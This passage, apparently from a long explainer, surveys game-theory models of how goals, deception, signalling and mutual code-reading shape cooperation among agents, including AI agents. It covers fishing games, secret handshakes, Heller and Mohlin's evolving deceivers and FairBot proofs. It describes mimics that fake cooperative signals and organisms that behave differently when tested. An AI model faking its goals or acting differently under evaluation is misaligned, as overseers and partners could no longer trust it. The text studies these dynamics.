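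Spiteful fishers do not reach an efficient outcome, which seems to contradict Dekel and colleagues, but the two models allow different goals to arise. Dekel and colleagues consider all possible preferences in games with a finite number of actions, whereas the lake model allows only a single scale from spite to altruism. A fisher that matched the spiteful residents' effort of 4.17 but fished at 3.33 with its own kind would earn 15.63 when fishing with residents, the same as they earn with each other, and 16.67 with its own kind, so it could invade. Whether visible goals lead to spite or restraint therefore depends partly on whether a more discriminating type appears.

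### Why payoff maximisers need not win

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2004), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, showed that the lake example generalizes. In almost every game of a broad class, and for almost every kind of bias, some amount of the bias benefits a player if others can see it. The bias might be altruism, spite, overconfidence or a concern for status.

Their argument separates two effects of a small bias. Let Π₁ be the rate at which an agent's payoff changes with its own action x, and Π₂ the rate at which it changes with the rival's action y. If the bias has strength τ, the payoff changes at the rate

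Π₁ · dx/dτ + Π₂ · dy/dτ

An unbiased agent chooses the action that maximises its payoff, so Π₁ is zero and a small move away from that action has almost no direct effect on its payoff. The second term, the rival's reaction, is generally not zero, so a small bias in the right direction raises the agent's payoff.

In the lake, mild spite raises a fisher's effort from 4 to 4.21. If the rival did not react, this would lower the fisher's payoff by 0.04. But the rival reduces its effort by 0.05, which raises the fisher's payoff by 0.11. Halving the bias would roughly halve the gain and cut the loss to a quarter, so a smaller bias gains more relative to what it loses, though its net gain is smaller.

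Any process that makes higher earners more common will therefore keep a population from settling on pure payoff maximisation. Heifetz and colleagues mention reproduction and imitation as such processes, and add that successful agents may take part in a larger share of all interactions. This last process is perhaps the closest fit for AI agents that customers use more or less often.

The theorem applies to games in which actions can vary by small amounts. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that gives its partner's payoff a weight of less than one quarter still always defects, so slight altruism has no effect. The theorem also does not specify which bias will spread. In *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel found conditions under which a population converges on one particular degree of bias, and applied them to overconfidence. With the lake's numbers,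 their formula implies that fishers will come to overestimate the basic return on effort by about 5 percent, overfish, and earn about 15.5 each.

The 2004 paper also concludes that in almost any strategic interaction, an employer can gain from a delegate whose preferences differ from the employer's own, provided the other side knows it. An owner might therefore want an AI negotiator that is more stubborn than the owner, and want to advertise that stubbornness. If rivals then copied the stubborn negotiators, everyone could end up with worse deals, as the fishers did.

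### When goals are hidden

If agents cannot see one another's goals, an agent's unusual goal no longer affects how the others act. A mildly spiteful fisher among maximisers would still fish harder, but its rivals would stay at 4, so it would earn 15.96 instead of 16.

An earlier version of *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) reports that when agents cannot see each other's preferences, payoff-maximising preferences are globally stable in a large set of environments, meaning that the population returns to them from any starting mix. When preferences are visible and agents interact in subgroups, preferences that take account of others' payoffs can displace payoff-maximising ones.

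Dekel and colleagues likewise found that, when preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. If assurance agents cooperate with strangers whose type they cannot see, they earn 3x while maximisers earn 1 + 4x, so they fall behind by 1 + x whatever their share x of the population. If they defect to be safe, they earn 1 like everyone else and have no advantage. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, trace this point to a 1998 paper by Werner Güth and Hartmut Kliemt, who showed that conditional cooperators cannot survive if they cannot tell whom to cooperate with.

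Hidden goals can still lead to good outcomes. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 2 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are strict equilibria, meaning that a hunter who switched alone would do worse. When preferences are hidden, every strict equilibrium is stable, so a population can remain at either. Which one it reaches depends on its history, as with tit-for-tat and permanent defection.

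### How visible goals need to be

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose that in each match both agents learn the other's type with probability p, and otherwise neither learns anything. Suppose also that assurance agents cooperate when they are unsure. They gain 2x on the maximisers in revealed matches and lose 1 + x in the others, so they come out ahead only if

p · 2x > (1 − p)(1 + x), which means p > (1 + x)/(1 + 3x)

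| Assurance agents' share of the population | Probability of being revealed that they need |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 25% | 71% |
| 50% | 60% |
| nearly 100% | 50% |

Trusting agents need almost perfect visibility when they are rare, because nearly every agent they meet is a maximiser. As they become more common, the visibility they need falls to 50 percent, but never below it. At 80 percent visibility, they spread once they make up more than about 14 percent of the population. At 40 percent, they decline whatever their share of the population.

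More cautious assurance agents, which defect when unsure, do much better when they start out rare. They earn 1 + 2px, which is more than 1 for any p above zero. Even if types are visible in only one match in a hundred, these agents slowly spread, because they defect in the other 99 and so risk nothing there.

Assurance agents may not stay cautious, however. If they expect their own kind to cooperate with strangers, they value cooperating with a stranger at 3x and defecting at 1 + x, where x is their share of the population, so they prefer to cooperate once they make up more than half of it. If they start trusting strangers at that point and p is only 30 percent, their share falls back to one half, where they no longer have reason to trust strangers. If they remain cautious, they take over, but they cooperate only in the 30 percent of matches where they recognise each other, and earn 1.6 on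 average instead of 3.

The general results of Dekel and colleagues have a similar asymmetry. For outcomes in which players do not randomise, almost perfect visibility leads to much the same conclusions as perfect visibility, and almost none mostly leads to the same conclusions as none. The exception is that an inefficient strict equilibrium can become unstable with even the slightest visibility. In the stag hunt, a population that hunts hares would be vulnerable to newcomers who hunt hares with strangers but hunt the stag when they recognise one another. Heifetz and colleagues (2007) add that a stable outcome may not exist when preferences are partly visible, because it would have to be efficient to survive when preferences are seen and a Nash equilibrium to survive when they are hidden. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, no outcome is both efficient and a Nash equilibrium.

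The exception depends on what "slight visibility" means. Dekel and colleagues consider a signal that rarely arrives but reveals the other agent's preferences completely when it does, and such a signal can start cooperation. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, considers signals that are almost uninformative and finds that every strict equilibrium is then stable, no matter how often agents receive them. Suppose 1 percent of agents are assurance agents and a signal identifies a stranger's type correctly 60 percent of the time. A stranger who looks like an assurance agent has only a 1.5 percent chance of being one, so anyone who cooperated on that evidence would nearly always be exploited, and cooperation could not start.

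In games like fishing, aggression has no such threshold. If rivals learn a fisher's goal in only 10 percent of matches, the benefit of spite falls to a tenth. But as spite gets milder, the fisher's own losses from it shrink faster than the benefit, so a weight below about 5 percent on harming the rival would still leave the fisher better off. Heifetz and colleagues found that overconfidence also persists when agents see one another's preferences in only some matches, or with limited error. The same holds if agents can misrepresent their preferences at some loss to themselves, although faked goals raise further problems.

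### Assortment in place of visibility

Cooperative goals can also spread without being visible at all, if agents tend to meet their own kind. Replace the assurance agents with agents that always cooperate. Suppose that with probability r an agent meets one of its own type, and otherwise it meets someone at random. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, while a defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − r)x. Cooperators earn more if

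r > (1 + x)/(3 + x)

Cooperators die out when r is below one third and take over when it is above one half. Between those values, the two types coexist. At r = 40 percent, for example, a third of the population cooperates. Cooperators succeed because they receive more of the benefits that other cooperators provide, even though individuals in this model do not recognise one another.

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull asked which goals would be stable in such a population if almost any goal could arise and nobody could see anyone else's. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, found a mixture of selfishness and a kind of morality. If π(x, y) is the material payoff from doing x when the other does y, an agent of this type maximises

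(1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

The first part is the agent's own payoff. The second is the payoff it would get if the other agent did the same thing. Giving weight to this second payoff is a version of Immanuel Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could want everyone to follow. The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of morality. An agent with κ = 0 simply maximises its own payoff.

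The stable degree of morality equals the index of assortativity, which is the probability that a rare mutant meets its own kind. To see why, call this probability σ and let the residents do y. A mutant that does x meets another mutant with probability σ and a resident otherwise, so its average payoff is

(1 − σ) · π(x, y) + σ · π(x, x)

This is the same expression as before, with σ in place of κ. Residents with κ = σ already choose the action that maximizes it, so a mutant can match their earnings by behaving as they do but cannot earn more. The full theorem needs technical conditions, including one that rules out ties between residents' best actions.

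In the lake game, when goals are hidden and σ is one quarter, the stable fishers put in an effort of 3.81 and earn 16.33 each, compared with 16 for payoff maximisers and 15.63 for the visibly spiteful fishers. In this game at least, fishers earn more with hidden goals and some assortment than with visible goals that differ only in spite or altruism.

This kind of morality differs from altruism. In the stag hunt, an altruist whose partner hunts hares will hunt hares too, because chasing the stag alone would do the partner no good. An agent whose degree of morality is above one half hunts the stag anyway, because both players would be better off if both did so. The result changes when groups, or the members within them, also compete with one another. In a later model of a population divided into groups, Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2020) found a third motive besides self-interest and the Kantian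 one, a concern with how other members of the group fare.

Alger and Weibull expect some assortment wherever people may have inherited their preferences from a common ancestor, or deal mainly with others from the same place, school or culture. A company that runs a whole team of AI agents on one model would produce a lot of assortment. There may be very little among agents from different companies that meet on an open market.

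### Correlation and evidential reasoning

In a 1994 article, *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms had connected assortment with a dispute about how a rational agent should estimate the results of an action. In causal decision theory, the agent counts only what the action causes. In evidential decision theory, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision*, the agent also counts what the action indicates about the rest of the world, including things the agent cannot influence.

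Suppose that 40 percent of a population cooperates and r is one half. Cooperators then meet cooperators 70 percent of the time and defectors meet them 20 percent of the time. The average payoffs are

Cooperators: 0.7 · 3 = 2.1

Defectors: 0.2 · 5 + 0.8 · 1 = 1.8

An evidential reasoner would calculate payoffs this way, using the probability of the partner's action given one's own. A causal reasoner would correctly object that the partner's choice is already fixed, so a cooperator who defected just this once, with the same partners, would average 3.8. But cooperation still spreads, because selection depends on what the two types actually earn, not on the higher payoff each cooperator could have earned by defecting.

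Skyrms argued that correlated pairing can let selection favour a strategy that causal reasoning rules out. This doesn't settle which decision theory is rational, and the agents need not reason. If they do reason, their goals become hard to identify. An agent that wants only its own payoff, and believes there is a probability σ that its partner will do the same as it does, maximises the same expression as a moral agent with κ = σ. The two behave identically as long as the selfish agent holds that belief, so selection cannot favour one over the other.

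### Choosing one's partners

In these models, chance or circumstance decides who meets whom. Agents that can choose their partners may create assortment themselves. Wang and Wu let two agents leave their current partners whenever both would rather pair with each other, and asked which preferences do at least as well as any competitor.

Pure selfishness can fail because selfish pairs may get stuck in an inefficient equilibrium. Caring only about the pair's total payoff can also fail, because partners can exploit an agent that prefers a deal giving its partner 9 and itself 1 to one giving them 4 each.

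Two combinations of these concerns succeed when agents can see each other's types. "Morally constrained selfish" agents want the highest total first, and then the largest share of it for themselves. "Parochial efficient" agents care about the total only when they are with their own type, and get no satisfaction from dealing with anyone else.

When agents can't see each other's types, only labels that carry some information about them, the morally constrained agents may lose their advantage. One that leaves a bad match risks being exploited by a new partner of another type, so it may stay. Parochial agents have less reason to hesitate, because a match with an outsider is worth nothing to them. They keep looking until they are matched with their own kind, and then they cooperate fully. Wang and Wu find that parochial agents always earn at least as much on average as any competing type.

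This result is less encouraging than the one about visible goals and efficiency. The agents that prosper are generous to one another and indifferent to everyone else. Hendrycks fears something similar from AI systems that share a lineage, though here the cause is the choice of partners rather than kinship. The model assumes that agents can find a new partner without any loss and that they know which types stand behind each label. An exploiter that could easily acquire a trusted group's label would have a strong incentive to do so. Agents that could read each other's source code would not have to rely on labels.

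## What happens when goals can be faked and checking is costly

In the models of fixed visibility, nothing agents do changes whether they can see one another's goals. But if others treat cooperators well, cheats gain by looking like cooperators, and cooperators gain by detecting cheats. Once signals, disguises and checks can evolve too, the outcome depends on how many resources they take and how often they work.

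### The secret handshake

Arthur Robson showed in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) how a signal can move a population out of a bad equilibrium, such as everyone hunting hare in the stag hunt. Newcomers who recognise one another by a gesture that nobody has used before can hunt stag together and hare with everyone else, so they take over. Nobody then gains by faking the gesture, because a hunter who makes it and goes after hares gets a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

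In the prisoner's dilemma, faking does benefit the faker. Handshakers, who cooperate only with those who give their signal, can invade a population of defectors in the same way. But mimics can then give the signal and defect, much as some Avida organisms behaved differently when tested. Once mimics have replaced the handshakers, the signal no longer identifies cooperators, and new handshakers can invade with a different one. The table shows the payoff each type gets, using the usual values, when newcomers make up a tenth of the population.

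| Residents | Newcomers | Residents earn | Newcomers earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defectors | Handshakers | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Handshakers | Mimics | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Mimics | Handshakers with a new signal | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied this cycle. They calculated that as new variants become extremely rare, the population cooperates half the time on average. The journal version, Wiseman and Yilankaya (2001), makes the weaker claim that it cooperates a positive fraction of the time. In their simulations, cooperation could last a long time, especially if its payoff was much higher than that of mutual defection and cheating added little to it. In some cases, though, a higher payoff for cheating increased cooperation, which surprised them.

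If sending the signal takes 0.1 points from each handshaker, handshakers earn more than defectors only once they exceed 5 percent of the population, so the first few need luck to spread. This loss does not deter mimics, who also lose 0.1 points but still get 5 points from a handshaker instead of 3. A penalty that falls only on mimics would deter them if it exceeded 2 points, so signals can stay honest without taking points from honest senders. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) constructs examples of such signals that stay honest even when the interests of sender and receiver conflict.

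A new handshake also needs an unused signal, because newcomers cannot recognize one another if the residents already use every available signal at random. Even if a signal is unused, the residents might treat anyone who sends it so badly that newcomers lose more from meeting residents than they gain from meeting one another.

### Frank's model of costly scrutiny

*Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* points out that agents have a reason to advertise their cooperativeness if they can choose their partners. Others then have to decide whether to believe the advertisement. The economist Robert Frank (1987) used the example of blushing in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*. A blush can embarrass a liar by exposing the lie, but a person known to blush can gain trust. Frank modeled which tastes would emerge because they commit people to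 actions they will later find unattractive.

Checking whether someone is trustworthy takes effort. Suppose a cooperator can pay c to find a partner who is certain to cooperate, and so earn 3 − c. A cooperator who doesn't check meets someone at random and earns 3x, where x is the share of cooperators. Checking is worthwhile if

3 − c > 3x, which means x < 1 − c/3

With c at 0.6, cooperators check as long as they make up less than 80 percent of the population. They earn 2.4 each, while defectors can pair only with each other and earn 1, so cooperators become more common. Above 80 percent, cooperators stop checking because a random partner is usually safe. Defectors then earn 1 + 4x, more than cooperators' 3x, so defectors become more common. The population therefore settles around 80 percent cooperators. At that share, defectors earn 4.2 in rounds when no cooperators check and 1 when all of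 them do. Both types average 2.4 if cooperators check in about 56 percent of rounds.

Under these assumptions, cooperators and defectors coexist. Checking is worthwhile because there are a few defectors, and it keeps their number low. Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* compares this with a world in which every defector is born with a D on the forehead. Defectors would then have to deal with one another and would die out. As the cost of checking, c, rises, more defectors survive. Cooperators would make up 95 percent of the population if c were 0.15 and 50 percent if c were 1.5. If c were above 2, a cooperator who checked would earn less than a defector, and cooperators would disappear.

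The result depends on how the search works. A fixed c means that finding a cooperator costs the same however rare cooperators are. Suppose instead that checking each stranger costs 0.48, and that cooperators keep looking until they find one another. When cooperators make up 80 percent of the population, a search takes 1.25 checks on average and costs 0.6, as before. When they make up 10 percent, it takes ten checks on average and costs 4.8, more than cooperation is worth. Under this assumption, cooperators spread only if they already make up more than 24 percent of the population.

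The upper limit is also uncertain, because unchecked partners are a random sample of the population only if few others check. If checkers pair off with one another, anyone who skips the check chooses from a pool with more defectors. That gives cooperators a reason to keep checking above 80 percent, and defectors might then die out after all.

The model also assumes that a check gives the right answer. Robert Frank later argued that emotions such as guilt are reliable signals because they are hard to fake. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, doubts this, since many psychopaths appear trustworthy. Collins suggests that fakers may be rare because people eventually catch them and their reputation suffers. If so, people rely more on a partner's past behaviour than on their face.

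Past behaviour is also difficult to use as evidence. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2016) studied players who see a few of each partner's earlier actions. They found that having even a small fraction of players who are committed to a fixed strategy destabilises every mechanism that earlier researchers had proposed for sustaining cooperation. They also found a new mechanism that is stable in many environments. Records of past behaviour can therefore support cooperation, but only if players respond to them in a particular way.

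### When the ability to deceive evolves

In Robert Frank's model, defectors don't get better at hiding that they are defectors. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) let preferences and the ability to deceive evolve together. Each agent has a preference over outcomes and a level of sophistication, which is a whole number starting at 1. Level 1 doesn't reduce an agent's fitness, and each higher level reduces it more. This reduction could stand for the energy that a larger brain needs, or for time a person spends learning to deceive instead of other skills.

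Agents meet at random. If one has a higher level than the other, it deceives the other with some probability. Agents of the same level cannot deceive each other. A deceiver sees its opponent's preferences and can make the opponent believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The opponent then chooses its best response to that false belief. If no deception occurs, both agents see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium according to those preferences. An agent's fitness is its material payoff minus a penalty for its level.

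Consider a population of naive agents, all at level 1, that play the prisoner's dilemma. They cooperate only if they expect their partner to cooperate for certain. A deceiver can persuade such an agent that it will cooperate, then defect and gain 5 − 3 = 2 points. Heller and Mohlin compare this gain with what they call the effective cost of deception, the lowest value over all higher levels n of

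kₙ / qₙ

where kₙ is the cost of level n and qₙ is the probability that an agent at that level deceives a naive one. Suppose level 2 costs 0.5 and succeeds 20 percent of the time, and level 3 costs 1.2 and succeeds half the time. The ratios are 2.5 and 2.4, so the effective cost is 2.4. Since this is more than 2, a rare deceiver does worse than the naive agents around it. At level 3, for example, it earns at most 3 + 0.5 · 2 − 1.2 = 2.8, compared with their 3.

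If level 3 instead succeeded 75 percent of the time, its ratio would be 1.6, and a deceiver could earn 3.3 and invade. To earn that much, the deceiver has to cooperate whenever its deception fails. An agent that always wanted to defect would get only 1 point in those matches, because its opponents would see its intention, and it would average 2.8. The successful invader is therefore an opportunist that defects when its deception works and cooperates in the remaining quarter of its matches.

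### Why only efficient outcomes can be stable

Heller and Mohlin's main result is that in almost every game, a population can be stable only if everyone plays the efficient outcome, the one with the highest total material payoff. This holds even if deception takes little effort and always works on less sophisticated agents. The proof uses Robson's handshake. Suppose the most sophisticated agents defect against one another. Equally sophisticated newcomers could treat everyone else as those agents do but cooperate with one another. Nobody can deceive the newcomers, and they recognise one another by their preferences, so they earn more than those agents and spread.

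Heller and Mohlin then extend the argument to the whole population. If two types play efficiently with their own kind but not with each other, each earns more when it meets its own kind. A type that becomes slightly more common by chance therefore gains an advantage and becomes more common still, so the mixture is unstable.

Deceivers do not simply take over, partly because they run out of agents to deceive. In a population of level 3 agents that cooperate with anyone who cooperates, each agent earns 1.8 after losing 1.2 to sophistication it no longer uses. A naive agent that always cooperates would earn 3 among them. In almost every game, all members of a stable population are therefore at level 1.

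However, a stable population may not exist. In the prisoner's dilemma, universal cooperation is the only candidate, and it is stable if the gain from defecting is no larger than the effective cost of deception. The proof relies on cooperators being able to punish an agent that would not always cooperate. Here they can do so by defecting, which holds that agent below the efficient payoff. If the gain is larger, no population is stable. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would then cycle endlessly between periods when nearly everyone is naive and cooperates and periods when several levels coexist and play inefficiently. Wiseman and Yilankaya's cycle makes this conjecture plausible.

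The result also relies on agents seeing each other's preferences perfectly whenever deception fails. If they see them with any probability below 1, Heller and Mohlin find that no population is stable in games like the prisoner's dilemma, however much effort deception takes. This is probably because cooperators need to be extremely strict. If they tolerated a small chance of defection, a newcomer could defect as often as they tolerated. But if strict cooperators sometimes cannot identify their partners, a few defectors in the population give them a reason to defect against every partner they cannot identify.

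This conclusion is harsher than the one about assurance agents, which needed only moderate visibility once they were common. Those agents faced a single kind of rival, whereas Heller and Mohlin allow newcomers with any preference. In the stag hunt, however, the efficient outcome is also a Nash equilibrium and can be stable at every degree of visibility.

Deception is deliberately very powerful in this model. Victims never learn from experience that a persuasive story is likely to be false. Heller and Mohlin justify this by assuming that every deceiver tells a different story, so nobody hears enough similar ones to learn from them. They expect the populations that are stable in the model to remain stable if deception is weaker.

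### When several levels of sophistication persist

Some games allow naive and sophisticated agents to coexist. In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, and every outcome has the same total. A more sophisticated player can trick a naive one into playing rock and then play paper. Equally sophisticated players choose at random and average 0.

Suppose level 2 costs 1 and always deceives level 1, and that any higher level costs more than 2. If 30 percent of players are at level 1, they lose to the 70 percent at level 2 and average −0.7. The level 2 players win 30 percent of their matches, which earns them 0.3, but their level costs 1, so they also average −0.7. Neither group gains on the other. Everyone would average 0 if nobody invested in deception, but any single player who stopped would be no better off. Levels that cost more than 2 cannot survive, because no player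 can gain more than the difference between always losing (−1) and always winning (1).

Heller and Mohlin found a more sociable version in the hawk-dove game, where agents can be peaceful or aggressive. Here preferences may depend on the opponent's type as well as on the actions. Two doves get 1 each and two hawks get nothing. A hawk that meets a dove gets more than 1, say 1.8, and the dove gets less, say 0.8. Every agent plays dove with its own type and wants to play hawk with all others. But when two agents differ in sophistication, the more sophisticated one deceives the other into playing dove.

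If level 2 costs 0.5 and a share y of the population has it, naive agents earn 1 − 0.2y and sophisticated ones earn 1.3 − 0.8y. Both earn 0.9 when y is 50 percent. If y rises further, sophisticated agents lose more than naive ones, so y falls back. With these numbers, level 3 would have to cost more than 0.9 to keep agents that have it from spreading. The population then consists of two groups whose members are peaceful toward their own group, and the sophisticated group exploits the naive one but earns no more than it does.

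This type of coexistence requires a hawk to gain more from a dove than the dove loses. Heller and Mohlin show that if the dove loses more, a population with these preferences cannot be stable.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

Philosophers reached the same problem by asking whether it is rational to be moral. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier compared a straightforward maximiser, which always takes the action that serves it best, with a constrained maximiser, which cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, even when it could gain by cheating them. Gauthier argued that it can be rational to become a constrained maximiser, because others will then offer opportunities they would not offer a cheat.

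This depends on what others can tell about an agent. Gauthier called agents transparent if others know their disposition for certain, opaque if others cannot tell, and translucent if others can judge it better than by guessing but sometimes make mistakes. He thought people were translucent. To see what translucency requires with the usual payoffs, let p be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind and gets exploited. In all other cases both players defect. If a share x of the population is constrained, constrained maximisers earn

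1 + 2px − q(1 − x)

and straightforward maximisers earn 1 + 4qx. Constraint therefore pays if

p/q > (1 + 3x) / 2x

If half the population is constrained, constrained agents have to succeed with one another (probability p) at least 2.5 times as often as cheats fool them (probability q). If only a tenth is constrained, the ratio has to exceed 6.5, and the required ratio never falls below 2. Transparent agents always meet the condition because q is zero, while opaque agents never meet it because nobody can tell them apart, so p equals q. The trusting assurance agents are a special case in which p is 1, since they cooperate unless they have identified a cheat.

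One objection is that an agent would do even better if it only appeared constrained. Jonathan Goodman sees such mimicry as a problem for theories that explain cooperation by prosocial preferences. He opens a 2023 article with Archbishop Richard Whately's remark on the maxim that honesty is the best policy: "he who is governed by that maxim is not an honest man". Someone who is honest only because it benefits them will cheat once it no longer does, and will make sure nobody can tell in advance.

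By this formula, a small increase in successful imitation can remove the advantage of constraint. Suppose half the population is constrained, p is 90 percent and q is 30 percent. The ratio of p to q is 3, and constrained agents do better than unconstrained ones. If cheats become slightly more convincing and q rises to 40 percent, the ratio drops to 2.25 and constrained agents no longer do better. Gauthier replied that constrained maximisers have good reason to get better at detecting cheats. They do, but cheats have just as much reason to get better at hiding, so the argument needs an account of which side wins. Heller and Mohlin provide one for their model.

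Complete transparency does not guarantee a good result either. Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman (2010) show in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk* that if players can observe each other's strategies with certainty, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself. Both players could cooperate, but one could also always cooperate while the other defects half the time, which gives them averages of 1.5 and 4 points respectively.

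### Danielson's agents that test one another

The philosopher Peter Danielson put Gauthier's argument into computer programs in *Artificial Morality* (1992). His agents can test how another agent would respond before they act. Besides agents that always cooperate or always defect, he described conditional cooperators, which cooperate with anyone who will cooperate with them, and reciprocal cooperators, which are more demanding. A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only if its own cooperation is necessary to get the other's. With the usual payoffs, the agent named in each row earns the following:

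| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Conditional | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Always defects | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional cooperator | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A reciprocal cooperator never earns less than a conditional cooperator, and it earns more whenever it meets an agent that always cooperates, because it exploits that agent. Danielson took this as a correction to Gauthier, whose constrained maximisers would not exploit such an agent, though many people would find the reciprocal cooperator less moral.

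If testing lowers an agent's score, however, reciprocal cooperators protect cooperation by exploiting agents that trust everyone. Suppose each test takes away 0.2 points. In a population of conditional cooperators, an agent that cooperates without testing earns 3 points while the others earn 2.8, so such agents spread until defectors can exploit them. The same process limits cooperation in Robert Frank's model. In a population of reciprocal cooperators, an agent that trusts everyone earns nothing, so it cannot spread, and agents keep testing. This protection fails if an agent can skip the test while looking as if it would have retaliated.

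### Who pays, and how often detection works

All these results can be compared using the usual payoffs. In each case, cooperation can last only if a particular cost or error rate passes a threshold.

| Model | Who bears the cost | Accuracy of detection | What cooperation requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret handshake | Everyone who signals | Perfect until mimics learn the signal | Mimics pay over 2 points more than honest agents |
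| Frank's scrutiny | Cooperators who check | Perfect after paying | Checking costs less than 2 points |
| Heller and Mohlin | Deceivers | Perfect unless deception succeeds | Cost of deceiving divided by its success rate is at least 2 |
| Gauthier's translucent agents | Nobody | Imperfect | Agents recognise their own kind more than 2 to 6.5 times as often as cheats fool them, depending on their share |
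| Danielson's agents | Agents that test | Perfect | Testing costs less than 2 points, and agents that skip it lose out |

The number 2 recurs because cheating a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3, and mutual cooperation earns each agent 3 instead of 1. But the models differ on the favourable side of the threshold. In Robert Frank's model, halving the cost of checking from 0.6 to 0.3 would raise the share of cooperators from 80 to 90 percent, and some defectors would survive at any cost above zero. In Heller and Mohlin's model, raising the cost of deception just past the threshold keeps deceivers out completely, because honest agents can see the true goals of any stranger who isn't deceiving them, at no cost. If looking had a cost for honest agents too, they would have the same reason as Frank's cooperators to stop once deceivers were rare.

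## Programs that read each other's code before acting

A stranger's signals can mislead, but a computer program, unlike an organism, can share its complete source code, the instructions that determine what it does. If two programs play a prisoner's dilemma and each receives the other's code before choosing, they can cooperate safely even if they are strangers and play only one round.

### Cooperating only with exact copies

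The economist R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz made it part of a general theory of program equilibrium, which he defined as a pair of programs such that neither owner could do better by submitting a different one. With the usual payoffs, two CliqueBots earn 3 points each. An owner who switched to any other program would face defection and earn at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium.

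CliqueBot works like a secret handshake that nobody can fake. A mimic would have to copy the whole program, including the part that cooperates.

CliqueBot is also extremely fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that such a program will defect against a version of itself that differs only by a comment, a note to human readers that doesn't affect what the program does. If two versions meet at random, a version with share x of the population earns 1 + 2x points on average, so the more common one drives out the other. A single CliqueBot with a corrected error would earn 1 point while the others earned 3, so selection would remove every improvement. With ten equally common versions, everyone would earn only 1.2 points.

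### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and his co-authors wanted a program that bases its choice on what the other program will do. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements. It can cooperate with programs whose code is very different from its own, including FairBots written in other programming languages.

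What two FairBots will do is harder to see. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. Vladimir Slepnev showed that they cooperate. Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. Each FairBot then finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and S is true.
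2. This follows from the programs' code alone, so the proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
3. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
4. A proof of S therefore exists. Both FairBots find it and cooperate.

Löb's theorem seems to produce a proof from nothing. Its proof uses a self-referential sentence L: "if L is provable, then S is true". Suppose L is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can prove that L is provable and combine this with L to prove S. By step 2, S is then true. This proves that if L is provable, S is true, which is L itself. The system has now proved L, so L is provable, and S follows.

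A similar argument for mutual defection would fail, because FairBot never acts on a proof of defection. It defects only when it can't find a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

A real program cannot search for proofs forever, but a version of Löb's theorem applies to proofs of limited length. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that two FairBots with the same limit on proof length cooperate once that limit is high enough.

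FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 5 points instead of 3. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. It therefore defects against CooperateBot, which would cooperate even with DefectBot. Barasz and his co-authors jokingly defend this exploitation by comparing CooperateBot to a cold virus. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something that would put its host in hospital, but nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends.

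### What selection does to these programs

The program in each row earns the following:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Leaving out CliqueBot, these payoffs are the same as those of Danielson's four agents, with FairBot as his conditional cooperator and PrudentBot as his reciprocal cooperator. Löb's theorem lets two such agents test each other without looping forever.

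Like the assurance agents with visible goals, FairBots can invade a population of defectors from any starting share. They earn 2x more than DefectBots, where x is their share, so the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)

The invasion begins slowly because rare FairBots hardly ever meet each other. They take about 51 units of time to grow from 1 to 50 percent, then fewer than 3 to reach 99 percent.

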